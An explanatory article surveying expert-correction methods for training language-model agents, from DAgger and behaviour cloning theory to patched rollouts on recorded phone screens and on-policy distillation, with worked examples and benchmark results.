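# Expert correction during rollouts of language-model agents

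## How expert correction works and the problem it answers

Expert correction is a way of training language-model agents in which an expert replaces some of the agent's wrong actions with better ones during a task, and the attempt continues from the corrected point. The expert may be a stronger model, a person, or a recording of someone doing the task properly. The method belongs to imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying an expert instead of by collecting rewards. It addresses an old problem in that field, which is that a system trained only on an expert's good work gets no practice in the situations its own mistakes create.

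### Turns, histories and rollouts

An agent here is a language model that works on a task by taking actions and reading the results. Suppose a coding agent receives a report that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. It responds with a line of reasoning and a command that searches the code for "February". The computer runs the command and returns a list of files as the observation. One response and the observation that follows it make up a turn. On later turns the agent opens a file, edits a function, runs the tests and submits a patch. The whole attempt is a rollout, and its record is a trajectory. A program then runs tests on the patch and marks the rollout a success or a failure.

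An agent's history at any turn is the task plus every action and observation so far. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this history as the agent's state, because it is the whole input from which the model produces its next action. The state therefore includes the agent's own earlier output. If the agent opens the wrong file on turn 2, the file's contents and the reasoning that led the agent to open it stay in the input on every later turn.

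*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that software tasks can run to 80 turns. In one rollout from the paper, the student, meaning the model in training, spends its first 29 turns trying and failing to find the bug. An expert model then takes over with the same history, finds the bug, writes and tests a patch, and solves the task.

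### Copying demonstrations, and what goes wrong

The simplest kind of imitation is behaviour cloning. A developer collects trajectories from an expert and trains the student to give the expert's action at each step a higher probability, given the history up to that step. For language models, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the expert's transcripts.

Every history in the training set comes from the expert's own trajectories, but in use the student's actions determine which histories come up. This mismatch is called covariate shift. Lauffer and colleagues point out that in a language-model agent it arises both in the environment (the files are in a state the expert would never have left them in) and in the agent's own earlier text. They converted trajectories into numerical representations, compared the student's with the expert's, and found that the mismatch grew as the trajectories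 went on.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) still gives the clearest example of the problem. Ross and his colleagues trained a controller to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planning program. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when right against one. The controller often ended up in that position and stayed stuck there. More demonstrations didn't help, because they didn't include that position either.

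Small error rates matter on long tasks because they compound. If an agent makes a mistake on 2% of its turns, it completes a 50-turn task without any mistakes with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. At a 1% error rate, the probability is about 61%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for task length, showing that an agent with per-step accuracy $p$ has a success rate of $s$ at a length of $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. The agent has an even chance of completing about 34 turns without a mistake at 98% accuracy, and about 69 turns at 99%.

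The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and independent from turn to turn, and that a single error makes the task fail. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments contradict the assumption about the error rate. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn. They then rewrote the models' histories so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even for models with over 200 billion parameters. The exception was Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that don't reason first, a mistake does damage in the environment and also adds a bad example to the model's own input.

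*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, which would give each agent a half-life. Later fits, including Ord's own, suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that these fits mix up changes in risk within a task with differences between tasks. An agent given both easy and hard tasks will fail the hard ones early, so the average failure rate will seem to fall over time as mostly easy tasks remain. Running the same task repeatedly can separate the two effects. The 36% therefore illustrates how errors accumulate but is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

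### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy was to let the student's own behaviour choose the situations and have the expert supply the answers. They called the algorithm DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation. It runs in rounds, and round $i$ goes like this:

1. Set a number $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. In the first round it is usually 1, so that the expert does everything.
2. Run rollouts with the mixture policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi_i$ the current student. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) At each step the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the student acts otherwise.
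3. At every state visited, whoever acted there, record the action the expert would take.
4. Add these pairs of state and expert action to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new student on the whole collection, lower $\beta$, and start again.

After the last round, keep whichever student does best on a validation test.

The expert acts on a share $\beta_i$ of the steps in round $i$ to get training started. An early student makes many mistakes and reaches states that a better student will never see, so labels there are less useful. A common schedule is $\beta_i = p^{\,i-1}$. With $p = 0.5$, the expert acts on all steps in round one, half in round two, and a quarter in round three. The theory requires only that the average of the $\beta_i$ approach zero over the rounds, and Ross and colleagues found that dropping straight from 1 to 0 often worked best.

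Mario was a mild exception. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, halving the expert's share each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 for the abrupt drop. The suspected reason is that without the expert's help, the early rounds filled the dataset with examples of Mario stuck in one place. Keeping the expert too long also slowed learning, and at $p = 0.9$ the controller was still improving when the 20 rounds ended. In a kart-racing game, where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off, the cloned driver did not improve with more laps of demonstration. The DAgger driver no longer fell off at all after 15 rounds.

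Ross and colleagues also gave bounds on how badly each method can do. Let $T$ be the number of turns and let each turn cost between 0 and 1, say 1 for a wrong action. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$. For behaviour cloning, let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the student disagrees with the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

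With 50 turns and a 2% error rate, the bound allows up to $2500 \times 0.02 = 50$ extra wrong turns, which is every turn of the task, so it rules out nothing. The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task has both more chances for a mistake and more turns that a mistake can spoil. If an agent with an error rate of one in a thousand gets every turn wrong after its first mistake, it loses about 1.3 turns on average in a 50-turn task and about 4.9, nearly four times as many, in a 100-turn task.

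For DAgger the bound is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a constant that does not grow with $T$. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states pooled over all $N$ rounds, which are increasingly the student's own. The symbol $u$ stands for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo any slip at the price of one turn, $u$ is 1, and the same 50 turns and 2% give an extra cost of 1, plus the constant. If recovery costs five turns, the figure is 5. If a slip is irreparable, $u$ can be as large as 50 and the advantage over cloning disappears. In the calendar example, opening the wrong file costs the expert a turn or two. Deleting the only copy of the source code is another matter.

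The guarantee asks for a good deal:

- An expert must be on hand to label every state the student reaches.
- Some policy within the student's reach must fit the expert well on the pooled states, which may be harder than fitting it on the expert's tidy ones, so $\varepsilon_N$ can exceed $\varepsilon$.
- The training loss must be strongly convex, roughly a bowl with a single bottom, and the loss of a neural network has no such shape.
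- The number of rounds must grow roughly as $uT$, or as $u^2T^2$ in the version for finite samples. With $u = 5$ and $T = 50$ even the smaller figure is in the hundreds, where Ross and colleagues ran 20.

DAgger's guarantee applies to the best student in the sequence, or to one drawn from it at random, but not necessarily to the last. For language models, the result is better read as an explanation of why DAgger should help than as proof that it will.

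### Whether the quadratic cost is inevitable

For more than a decade the $T^2$ was the standard argument for bringing in an expert during rollouts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning need not pay it. They accept that a student with a fixed error rate per turn can do as badly as the bound allows. Their question is how much error remains after training on $n$ demonstrations, and the answer depends on the loss. With the logarithmic loss, which penalises the student by minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action, and which language models use anyway, the student falls short of a deterministic expert's expected reward by at most

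$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$R$ is the largest total reward a rollout can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could learn (a measure of its capacity), and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound does not contain $T$. On a pass-or-fail task, $R$ is 1, so if the logarithm were 100 and there were 10,000 demonstrations, the student's success rate would be at most 8 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task took 50 turns or 500.

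The proof uses the probability that the student departs from the expert at any point in a whole trajectory. The two trajectories are identical up to the first departure, so this probability is the same on the expert's rollouts as on the student's. Switching from one set of states to the other therefore adds no extra factor of $T$, whereas it did in the older argument.

The result depends heavily on its conditions. The student must be able to represent the expert exactly and must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. The total reward must not grow with the length of the task, or the error can again grow linearly with length. The expert must also be deterministic. If it acts partly at random, the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and if every step also carries its own reward, the quadratic dependence on length can return. Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues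 also prove that no online method, including DAgger, can improve on cloning in every case. Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. The student's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task in a walking simulation and an Atari game. It did grow in an exercise where the model had to close open brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complex expert.

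Interaction can still help, as one of their constructed examples shows. In it, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any error in it is easy to repair on the second step. A cloning student has to learn the hard first action, while a student that can query the expert after its own first step needs to learn only the repair.

Later work has tested the result by dropping its assumptions one at a time. When a small model copies a large one, the least plausible assumption is that the student can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that without this assumption the error of a cloned model can again grow with sequence length, even when a good model exists within the student's class. This does not by itself favor DAgger, because the same barrier holds for any objective that adds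 up losses step by step, and the paper explicitly includes the objectives of online imitation.

The case for interaction is stronger when the expert is noisy. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that the expert follows a good policy but takes a stray action with probability $\eta$ at each turn, and that the student should match the good policy without the noise. The number of demonstrations needed for cloning then grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of turns. Over 50 turns, that is a factor of less than 3 at 2% noise and about 70,000 at 20% noise. If the student can instead query the same noisy expert at states it visits itself, the growth is only polynomial in $T$. In their tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, online training clearly beat cloning when the expert was noisy, and the two were close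 when it was clean.

Foster and colleagues count labelled trajectories, a measure that doesn't distinguish between correcting one action and labelling all fifty turns of a rollout. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. They prove that, by this measure, a variant of DAgger in which the expert labels one state per rollout beats cloning, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from and an interactive label does not take too much more effort than a recorded one. They tested their method on four simulated movement tasks of 1,000 steps each, and on several it matched or beat cloning with half the labels.

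In theory, then, correction may help a language-model agent, but it is not guaranteed to. The conditions under which cloning is provably as good as any other method will often not hold, because students are often smaller than their experts and experts sometimes make stray moves. Experiments have to measure how much correction helps in those cases.

### Whose action runs, and whose action the student learns

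DAgger separates two choices that cloning combines. The first is whose action the environment executes, which determines the histories that later turns start from. The second is whose action serves as the training target at a given history. Hsieh, Hu and colleagues (2026) classify the common ways of building training data for agents by these two choices in *JudgeMix*. The table below follows their scheme, with the row on distillation adjusted to match the scoring that Li and colleagues describe.

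| Method | Action executed | Training target | Turns used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | Expert's | Expert's | All |
| Rejection sampling | Student's | Student's own | All turns of successful rollouts |
| On-policy distillation (OPD) | Student's | Student's own tokens, weighted by the teacher's score | All |
| DAgger | Expert's or student's, by chance | Expert's | All |
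| Mid-rollout takeover | Student's up to a random turn, then expert's | Expert's | Expert's turns only |

In the calendar bug example, the student might propose opening the wrong file when the expert would search for the date function. A DAgger rollout may well open that file. The training target for that turn is still the expert's search, and on the next turn the expert must choose an action with the wrong file open. A correction, in the strict sense, replaces the student's proposal with the search before anything runs, so the wrong file never enters the history. Letting the mistake run gives the student practice in recovering from it, but may leave the rollout in a hopeless state. Replacing the mistake keeps the rollout productive but removes that practice.

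The methods in the remaining rows also have drawbacks. In rejection sampling, the student generates whole rollouts and trains on its successes. This keeps the training data to the student's own histories, but limits it to tasks the student can already solve occasionally. In the takeover method of Lauffer and colleagues, the expert finishes the rollout the student began, so that a test can check the final patch. They discard the failures and train only on the expert's part. But the expert chooses every action after the switch, and Hsieh and colleagues object that this part of the trajectory has the same mismatch as a pure demonstration.

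Methods also differ in how they measure the gap between student and expert, and two measures recur throughout this literature. Both are forms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Forward KL averages over what the teacher does:

$$D(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)=\sum_a \pi^*(a)\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}.$$

Forward KL is large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher often does. Reverse KL swaps the two policies and averages over what the student does, so it is large when the student often does something the teacher would rarely do.

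Forward and reverse KL can disagree about which student copies the teacher better. For example, suppose the teacher searches the code 49.5% of the time, runs the failing test 49.5% of the time and deletes the file 1% of the time. Student A searches 98% of the time and takes each of the other actions 1% of the time. Student B searches 30% of the time, runs the test 30% of the time and deletes the file 40% of the time. Forward KL rates A as the worse copy (1.59 against 0.46) because A rarely runs the test, which is one of the teacher's two good moves. Reverse KL rates B as worse (1.18 against 0.63) because B often deletes the file, which the teacher rarely does.

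Supervised fine-tuning on samples of the expert's actions amounts to minimising forward KL. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student generates the rollout and a teacher model scores its tokens. The AI company Thinking Machines uses reverse KL for each token in its write-up *On-Policy Distillation*. Jin, Min and colleagues report in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL makes the student's output less varied and gives an unstable signal where the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens. They add a forward KL term to counter this.

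Reverse KL on the student's own histories also gauges covariate shift. Li and colleagues measured a 4-billion-parameter coding agent's divergence from its teacher on 100 tasks at several stages of fine-tuning on expert trajectories. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training on demonstrations continued. During that later training, the student drifted further from the expert in the situations its own actions produced, even as it practiced copying the expert's demonstrations.

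Researchers correct agents in four ways. The first replaces the agent's action with the recorded one when it departs from a demonstration, which requires no live environment. The second, which is closest to DAgger, has a live expert take some of the turns, on a schedule or at random, whether or not the agent was about to make a mistake. The third has a judge check each proposed action and calls in the expert only when the judge finds an error. The fourth leaves the agent's mistakes in the rollout and corrects only the training target.

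## Putting the agent back on a recorded path

A recording takes fewer resources than any other kind of expert because nothing has to run live. If someone has done a task properly and saved every screen and action, a training program can compare the student's actions with the recorded ones and return the student to the recorded path when it strays. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for GUI agents, which operate a phone or computer through its graphical user interface. The model receives a screenshot and replies with some reasoning and an action, such as a tap, a swipe or typed text.

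### Live practice is costly, and recordings leave something out

A GUI agent can practise on a real phone or an emulator, but this is slow. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, puts a single live step at 0.5 to 2 seconds. Training on 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each and ten steps per attempt, would take 80,000 steps, or between 11 and 44 hours of waiting on one device. The survey also warns that a mistaken deletion or purchase may be irreversible.

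More devices shorten the wait but complicate the system. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes going from 32 parallel environments to 512 to speed up learning. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the scheduling problem this creates. Phones' response times vary with the task, the state of the device and the network, so a system that waits for every phone leaves its processors idle. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes engineering as an equal obstacle, because each new app needs a simulator or a program that checks for success, and building one can take more work than recording good demonstrations.

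Recordings avoid these costs, but the usual ways of training on them treat each step as a separate exercise. The student sees a recorded screen and the steps that led to it, and must produce the recorded action. SFT trains on that action directly. In offline reinforcement learning (RL), the student samples several answers, the program scores them against the recorded action, and training makes the better answers more likely. Either way, the history contains only recorded screens and actions. In use, it contains the student's own actions, the resulting screens, and the reasoning the student wrote before each action. Because the recorded histories lack this reasoning, the textual part of covariate shift arises even if the agent makes no mistakes.

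Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, measured how much this matters by testing eight models on recorded phone tasks. Wherever a model had chosen the recorded action, they replaced the recorded step in the history with the model's own output and kept the screens the same. The share of correct next actions rose for all eight models, by between 0.05 and 3.7 percentage points. In further tests on one of the agents, accuracy kept rising as they inserted more of its own output, and recent steps mattered more than early ones. The effect on a single step is modest, but it could add up over the many steps of a phone task.

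### A rollout on recorded screens

In semi-online RL, Lu and colleagues' method, the student builds its own history while the screens come from a recording. At each turn the student sees the current recorded screen and its own earlier reasoning and actions, then proposes an action. If the proposal matches the recorded action, it goes into the history. If it doesn't, a component called the Patch Module puts the recorded action into the history instead. In both cases the rollout continues with the next recorded screen. The patch threshold limits the number of replacements, and a mismatch after that limit is reached ends the rollout. The final version of UI-S1 allows one replacement.

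Suppose the task is to set an alarm for 6 pm, and the recording has five steps:

| Turn | Recorded action | Student's proposal | Action in the history | Next screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the Clock app | Open the Clock app | Student's | Clock |
| 2 | Tap "Alarm" | Tap "Alarm" | Student's | List of alarms |
| 3 | Tap "+" | Tap the existing 6 am alarm | Recorded (the patch) | Time picker |
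| 4 | Choose 6:00 pm | Choose 6:00 pm | Student's | Time picker at 6:00 pm |
| 5 | Tap "OK" | Tap "OK" | Student's | None: the task is complete |

On turn 4, the student reads a history in which it tapped "+". The history omits its tap on the 6 am alarm and the reasoning behind that tap. Without the patch, the rollout would have ended on turn 3, and the student would not have practiced choosing the time or saving the alarm. If the student had also got turn 5 wrong, the rollout would have ended there.

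Patches matter because a weak student rarely reaches the later steps alone. If it matches the recording with probability $p$ on each turn, independently of the other turns, it reaches turn $t$ unaided with probability $p^{t-1}$. One patch raises this to

$$p^{t-1} + (t-1)\,p^{t-2}(1-p).$$

For a student that matches 70% of the time, the chance of reaching turn 5 rises from 24% to 65%.

Lu and colleagues' test on recorded tasks suggests how much of each recording would go unused if the agent were not put back on the path. In this test, the agent keeps its own history and stops at its first mismatch with the recording. The base model got through an average of 16.8% of a task, and the finished UI-S1 model got through 32.4%. Some of the mismatches may have been valid actions that the recording did not contain.

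### Filling in the reasoning behind a patched action

The student normally writes reasoning before it acts, but the recording supplies only an action, so each patch lacks reasoning. Lu and colleagues tried leaving the reasoning out. They also tried having another model, such as DeepSeek-R1, write reasoning that led to the recorded action. In a further variant, they gave the student the correct action as a hint and had it write the reasoning. They prompted it to conceal the hint so that the text would read like an ordinary decision.

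They compared the variants on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks that an agent carries out in a live Android environment. The scores below are percentages of tasks completed, with at most one patch per rollout:

| Reasoning behind the patched action | 200 training samples | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patching | 21.0 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| None | 24.0 | 29.1 | 34.0 |
| Written by another model | 19.7 | 25.0 | 24.6 |
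| Written by the student, given the answer | 25.0 | 28.2 | 31.4 |

Reasoning from another model did more harm than good at all three data sizes. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a clash between the other model's style of reasoning and the student's. Another possible cause is missing history. In their formulas, the other model receives only the task, the current screen and the recorded action, while the student also receives the history. The other model's reasoning therefore can't refer to what the agent has already done. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

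The choice between an empty gap and the student's own reasoning is less clear. One AndroidWorld task is worth about 0.9 points, so the difference between 34.0 and 31.4 is three tasks. With 200 samples, the student's own reasoning scored higher, and with 1,000 it also scored slightly higher on the test with recorded tasks (24.8 against 24.4, averaging progress and completion). Lu and colleagues left the gap empty in their final model, partly because an empty gap takes no compute to generate.

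The benefit of patching is also small for a test of this size. The gain from 30.0 to 34.0 is fewer than five tasks, and the standard error of a single run at that success rate is about 4.4 points. But patches without reasoning improved the score at every data size, and in a separate set of runs one patch raised it from 25.6 to 28.0. Because the gains are consistent, patching probably does help, but only by a few points.

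### How much the whole method gains

Lu and colleagues also compared semi-online RL with the usual ways of training on recordings, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, and the same dataset. The table adds two more live tests, AITW-Gen with 300 phone tasks and MiniWob++ with 92 short web tasks.

| Training | AndroidWorld | AITW-Gen | MiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
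| SFT | 21.7 | 58.9 | 46.7 |
| Offline RL on recorded histories | 15.7 | 54.6 | 53.3 |
| Semi-online RL | 30.4 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| SFT, then semi-online RL | 34.0 | 74.3 | 60.9 |

Offline RL barely changed the AndroidWorld score, even though it raised the share of correct actions from 52.7% to 59.0% on recorded tasks with a perfect history, the setting it trained on. One live task was to copy transactions from a picture of a receipt into a new file. The agent trained with offline RL planned to move on to the next app but ended the task instead. The SFT agent lost information it needed and tried to create a file that already existed. UI-S1 kept the details through all 12 steps.

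Semi-online RL without patches accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over SFT. The score rises from 21.7 with SFT to 30.0 when semi-online RL without patches follows, and to 34.0 with one patch. The two-thirds estimate assumes that the run without patches had the same SFT warm-up as the final model, which the paper doesn't state outright. Semi-online RL uses both the student's own history and a reward that takes later steps into account, so its gain over offline RL can't be attributed to the history alone.

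Lu and colleagues report the gain on AndroidWorld as both +12.0 and +19.1 because they used two baseline scores for the same untrained model. The trained model scored 34.0, while the untrained model has a published score of 22.0 and scored 14.9 with their own prompt. The +19.1 figure better measures what training added, since it compares the untrained model under their prompt with the model they trained on that prompt. The +12.0 figure is closer to what a user would gain, because the untrained model does better with a different prompt.

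Models of other sizes improved as well. Without the SFT warm-up, a 3-billion-parameter model went from 5.0 to 13.1 on AndroidWorld, and a 32-billion-parameter model from 28.3 to 38.9.

The best argument for the method is that UI-S1, without any live practice, beat MobileGUI-7B, which learned by exploring a phone environment. MobileGUI-7B scored 30.0 on AndroidWorld and 65.3 on AITW-Gen, and UI-S1 scored higher on both. This shows that an agent trained only on recordings can match one that practised live. It doesn't show that recordings are better than live practice, because the two agents also differ in their training data and much else.

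### The consequences that a recording can't supply

On a real phone, a tap on the 6 am alarm would probably open that alarm for editing. The agent would have to notice the mistake and go back, or it would change the wrong alarm. In the patched rollout, the time picker for a new alarm appears instead. The student may learn to tap "+", but it never sees what its mistake would have caused and gets no practice in undoing it. Ross and colleagues' Mario controller had the same gap in its training.

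Patching also keeps mistakes out of the history. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors in a model's input made later errors more likely, at least in models that don't reason first. A student trained with patches sees its own earlier text only from turns where it matched the recording. The method therefore addresses the textual part of covariate shift for an agent that is doing well, but not the environmental part.

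Ye, Han and colleagues (2026), in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, compared RL with and without real consequences. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned phone agent, which completed 74.9% of the tasks on their basic test. RL on previously collected trajectories, where the student's actions never ran, left it at 73.9%, while the same algorithm on live devices raised it to 82.0%. The run on collected trajectories used no patches, so it resembles Lu and colleagues' offline RL more than their semi-online method, and it gained just as little. For this agent, live consequences added about eight points over plain replay, but the experiment didn't test how many of those points patching could have recovered.

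Ye and colleagues met the same limit when they repaired failed rollouts. If an agent went wrong at one step, they kept the steps before it and had a stronger model, or in hard cases a person, supply the right action. But they couldn't return the phone to its earlier state to run that action, so the repair gave them one corrected step and no record of what would have followed. To get a sequence in which an agent makes a mistake, notices it and recovers, they had to wait for the next round of live rollouts.

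Other developers have added live practice for similar reasons. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes agents trained only on static data as brittle in new layouts and unexpected intermediate states. At the Alibaba laboratory that built UI-S1, live RL raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter MAI-UI agent from 64.7 to 70.7. In one example from *MAI-UI Technical Report*, the trained agent has to delete duplicate expenses. It opens the wrong app, corrects itself and finishes the task, a kind of recovery that recordings of flawless work don't contain.

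### What later work kept and changed

*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor, and it keeps the recordings but drops the patches. The student proposes eight actions at every recorded screen. The program links these into eight candidate trajectories and cuts each one at its first invalid action, judged against the recording. Valid steps before the cut earn a positive reward, and the invalid action earns a penalty. On recorded tasks of at least 14 steps, this method peaked at about 66% correct actions, while RL with a simpler reward levelled off at 58 to 60%.

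SOLAR-RL started from the same base model as UI-S1 and scored 33.7 on AndroidWorld, averaged over four runs, compared with UI-S1's 34.0. The similar scores don't show that patches are unnecessary, because Zhou and colleagues trained on about 15,000 trajectories, whereas Lu and colleagues used 1,000 samples in the RL stage, and the rewards also differ. The main limit of both methods is that they depend on what the recordings contain. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't encounter pop-ups, delays or unusual app behaviour that the recordings lack, and that their method does not replace live interaction.

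Qu and colleagues use the semi-online idea to test agents instead of training them. When a model departs from the recording, they put the recorded step into its history and continue, which is patching without reasoning and without a threshold. Lu and colleagues had reported that scores on their own test, which stops at the first mismatch, predicted AndroidWorld scores with an $R^2$ of 0.934, compared with 0.470 for an ordinary test on recorded histories. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one score that another accounts for.)

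Qu and colleagues found a smaller advantage across six models, with 0.62 for their semi-online test and 0.48 for the ordinary one. The two semi-online tests follow different rules, and six models are too few for a precise estimate. Both results support letting a model keep its own history, but Qu and colleagues' result gives less reason to trust a recording as a substitute for a live phone. They also say that their test does not replace live evaluation.

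UI-S1's scores are also far below the current best. Its 34.0 on AndroidWorld was the highest among open models of its size in Lu and colleagues' own comparison, but that comparison left out two open 7-billion-parameter agents from August 2025. Zhou and colleagues list these at 49.1 (UI-Venus-Navi-7B) and 66.4 (GUI-Owl-7B). By September 2026, Ye and colleagues listed several agents above 80, including one with 4 billion parameters, and their own agent, BlueLM-GUI, reached 84.9. This gap is only weak evidence about patching, because the newer agents start from much stronger models. BlueLM-GUI's base model scored 71.1 before Ye and colleagues trained it. A student that strong should need fewer patches, and a larger share of its remaining failures may come from the odd situations that recordings leave out. If so, patching would help it less than it helped UI-S1.

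Recordings are still useful where live practice is dangerous or too expensive. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* recommends offline methods before any live use for tasks with irreversible consequences, and live RL where the environment is easy to reset. *GUI-Libra* (2026) also relies on recorded trajectories, and argues that existing collections still have much untapped potential. It lists the expense, slowness and infrastructure needs of live RL as obstacles to going further.

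*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) offers another way to reach the late steps of a task. Its training system saves intermediate states of a live environment and starts rollouts from them, so the student doesn't have to repeat the opening steps. It picks states where the student's sampled actions disagree with one another, which suggests the student is unsure what to do. Training begins with single decisions at these states, then extends to the rest of the task and finally to whole tasks from the start. In the alarm example, the student could begin at the list of alarms, tap the wrong one and have to deal with the screen that opened. The student practices late steps, as it does with patches, but also faces the consequences of its actions, which patches remove. This requires a live environment whose state the developer can save and restore. Ye and colleagues could not do this with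 their phones, which had live apps and signed-in accounts.

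## Letting an expert take some of the turns

Unlike a recording, a live expert can act from any situation the student gets into. Several groups of researchers use this to help weak students. They argue that a weak student working alone goes wrong so early that it learns little from the rest of the rollout. They therefore have an expert take some of the turns, and fewer as the student improves. They choose the expert's turns by a schedule or at random.

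### Two early versions

Text agents learned this way before large language models became standard. In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built a set of household tasks in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands, such as opening a drawer or heating a mug. They first tried reinforcement learning, which made no real progress because random typing almost never produces a valid command. They estimated the chance at about $7 \times 10^{-44}$ for a string of ten tokens. They then used DAgger with a scripted expert that splits each task into subgoals. The expert's assistance fell steadily from 100% to 1% over 50,000 attempts.

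The DAgger agent completed 19% of test tasks in familiar rooms and 22% in unfamiliar ones. An otherwise identical agent that cloned recorded demonstrations completed 10% and 9%. Shridhar and colleagues also report 40% and 37% for the DAgger agent with a search procedure that tries other commands when one fails. In familiar rooms, the search accounts for 21 of the 30 points between the best agent and the agent that cloned demonstrations.

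Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, had dealt with another weakness of DAgger, which is that it counts every disagreement with the expert equally. They imagine a car learning to drive near a cliff. After the car goes over the edge, the expert just steers straight ahead, and that is easy to copy. A student that drives off the cliff immediately could agree with the expert on almost every step. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures what each action leads to:

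1. The student runs the task up to a random turn.
2. It tries some action there.
3. The expert finishes the task, and the program records the total cost from that turn on, called the cost-to-go.
4. A new student learns, from all the data so far, to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

After enough rounds, the student's expected cost satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\,\varepsilon_{\text{class}}.$$

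Here $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost-to-go of the actions chosen by the best policy the student could learn, compared with the best action at each state in the data. If a 50-turn task has an average extra cost of 0.04 per decision, the student does at most 2 units worse than the expert. DAgger's bound multiplies every error by $u$, the cost of the worst one, whereas AggreVaTe weights each error by its own extra cost-to-go, so a harmless departure adds nothing and an irreparable one counts in full. AggreVaTe's bound requires a no-regret learner, whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight.

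AggreVaTe can fail when the expert is much better than any student could be. Ross and Bagnell describe a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. If the expert needs 10 minutes by the short road and 20 by the long one, the expert's cost-to-go is lower on the short road. The student therefore learns to take the short road, then falls off because it can't steer as precisely as the expert. It would have done better on the long road, which the expert never chooses.

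Current methods for language models use AggreVaTe's rollouts, in which the student starts and the expert finishes, but they train the student to copy the expert's actions instead of training on the cost-to-go. A small model that copies a much larger one could therefore still learn to start on approaches that only the larger model can complete.

### What happens when a weak student works alone

On-policy distillation (OPD) is the natural comparison, because the student takes every turn and the teacher only scores those turns. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which OPD stops working. They measured the teacher's perplexity on the student's text, which is low when the teacher gives the text a high probability. The perplexity is 2 if the teacher gives every token a probability of one half,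 and 10 if that probability is one tenth.

Under OPD, the teacher's perplexity rose with each turn of the rollout, and training from step 100 to step 200 lowered it only slightly. Li, Zheng and colleagues conclude that small errors push the rollout into situations unfamiliar to the teacher, and that its scores are then least reliable where the student most needs them. *TCOD* (2026) had reported a similar pattern on ALFWorld, where the KL divergence between teacher and student grew with each turn.

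High perplexity shows that the teacher would have written something else, but the teacher may still know how to continue. An experienced programmer may be surprised by a beginner's clumsy code and still know exactly how to fix it. Lauffer and colleagues provide some evidence that an expert can often recover from a student's opening turns. When their 32-billion-parameter student began coding tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over partway, the pair solved 62.3% of them, while the student alone solved 36% in a separate collection of rollouts. The tasks came from a set that Claude had worked through before, so the student's start may have caused some of the failures.

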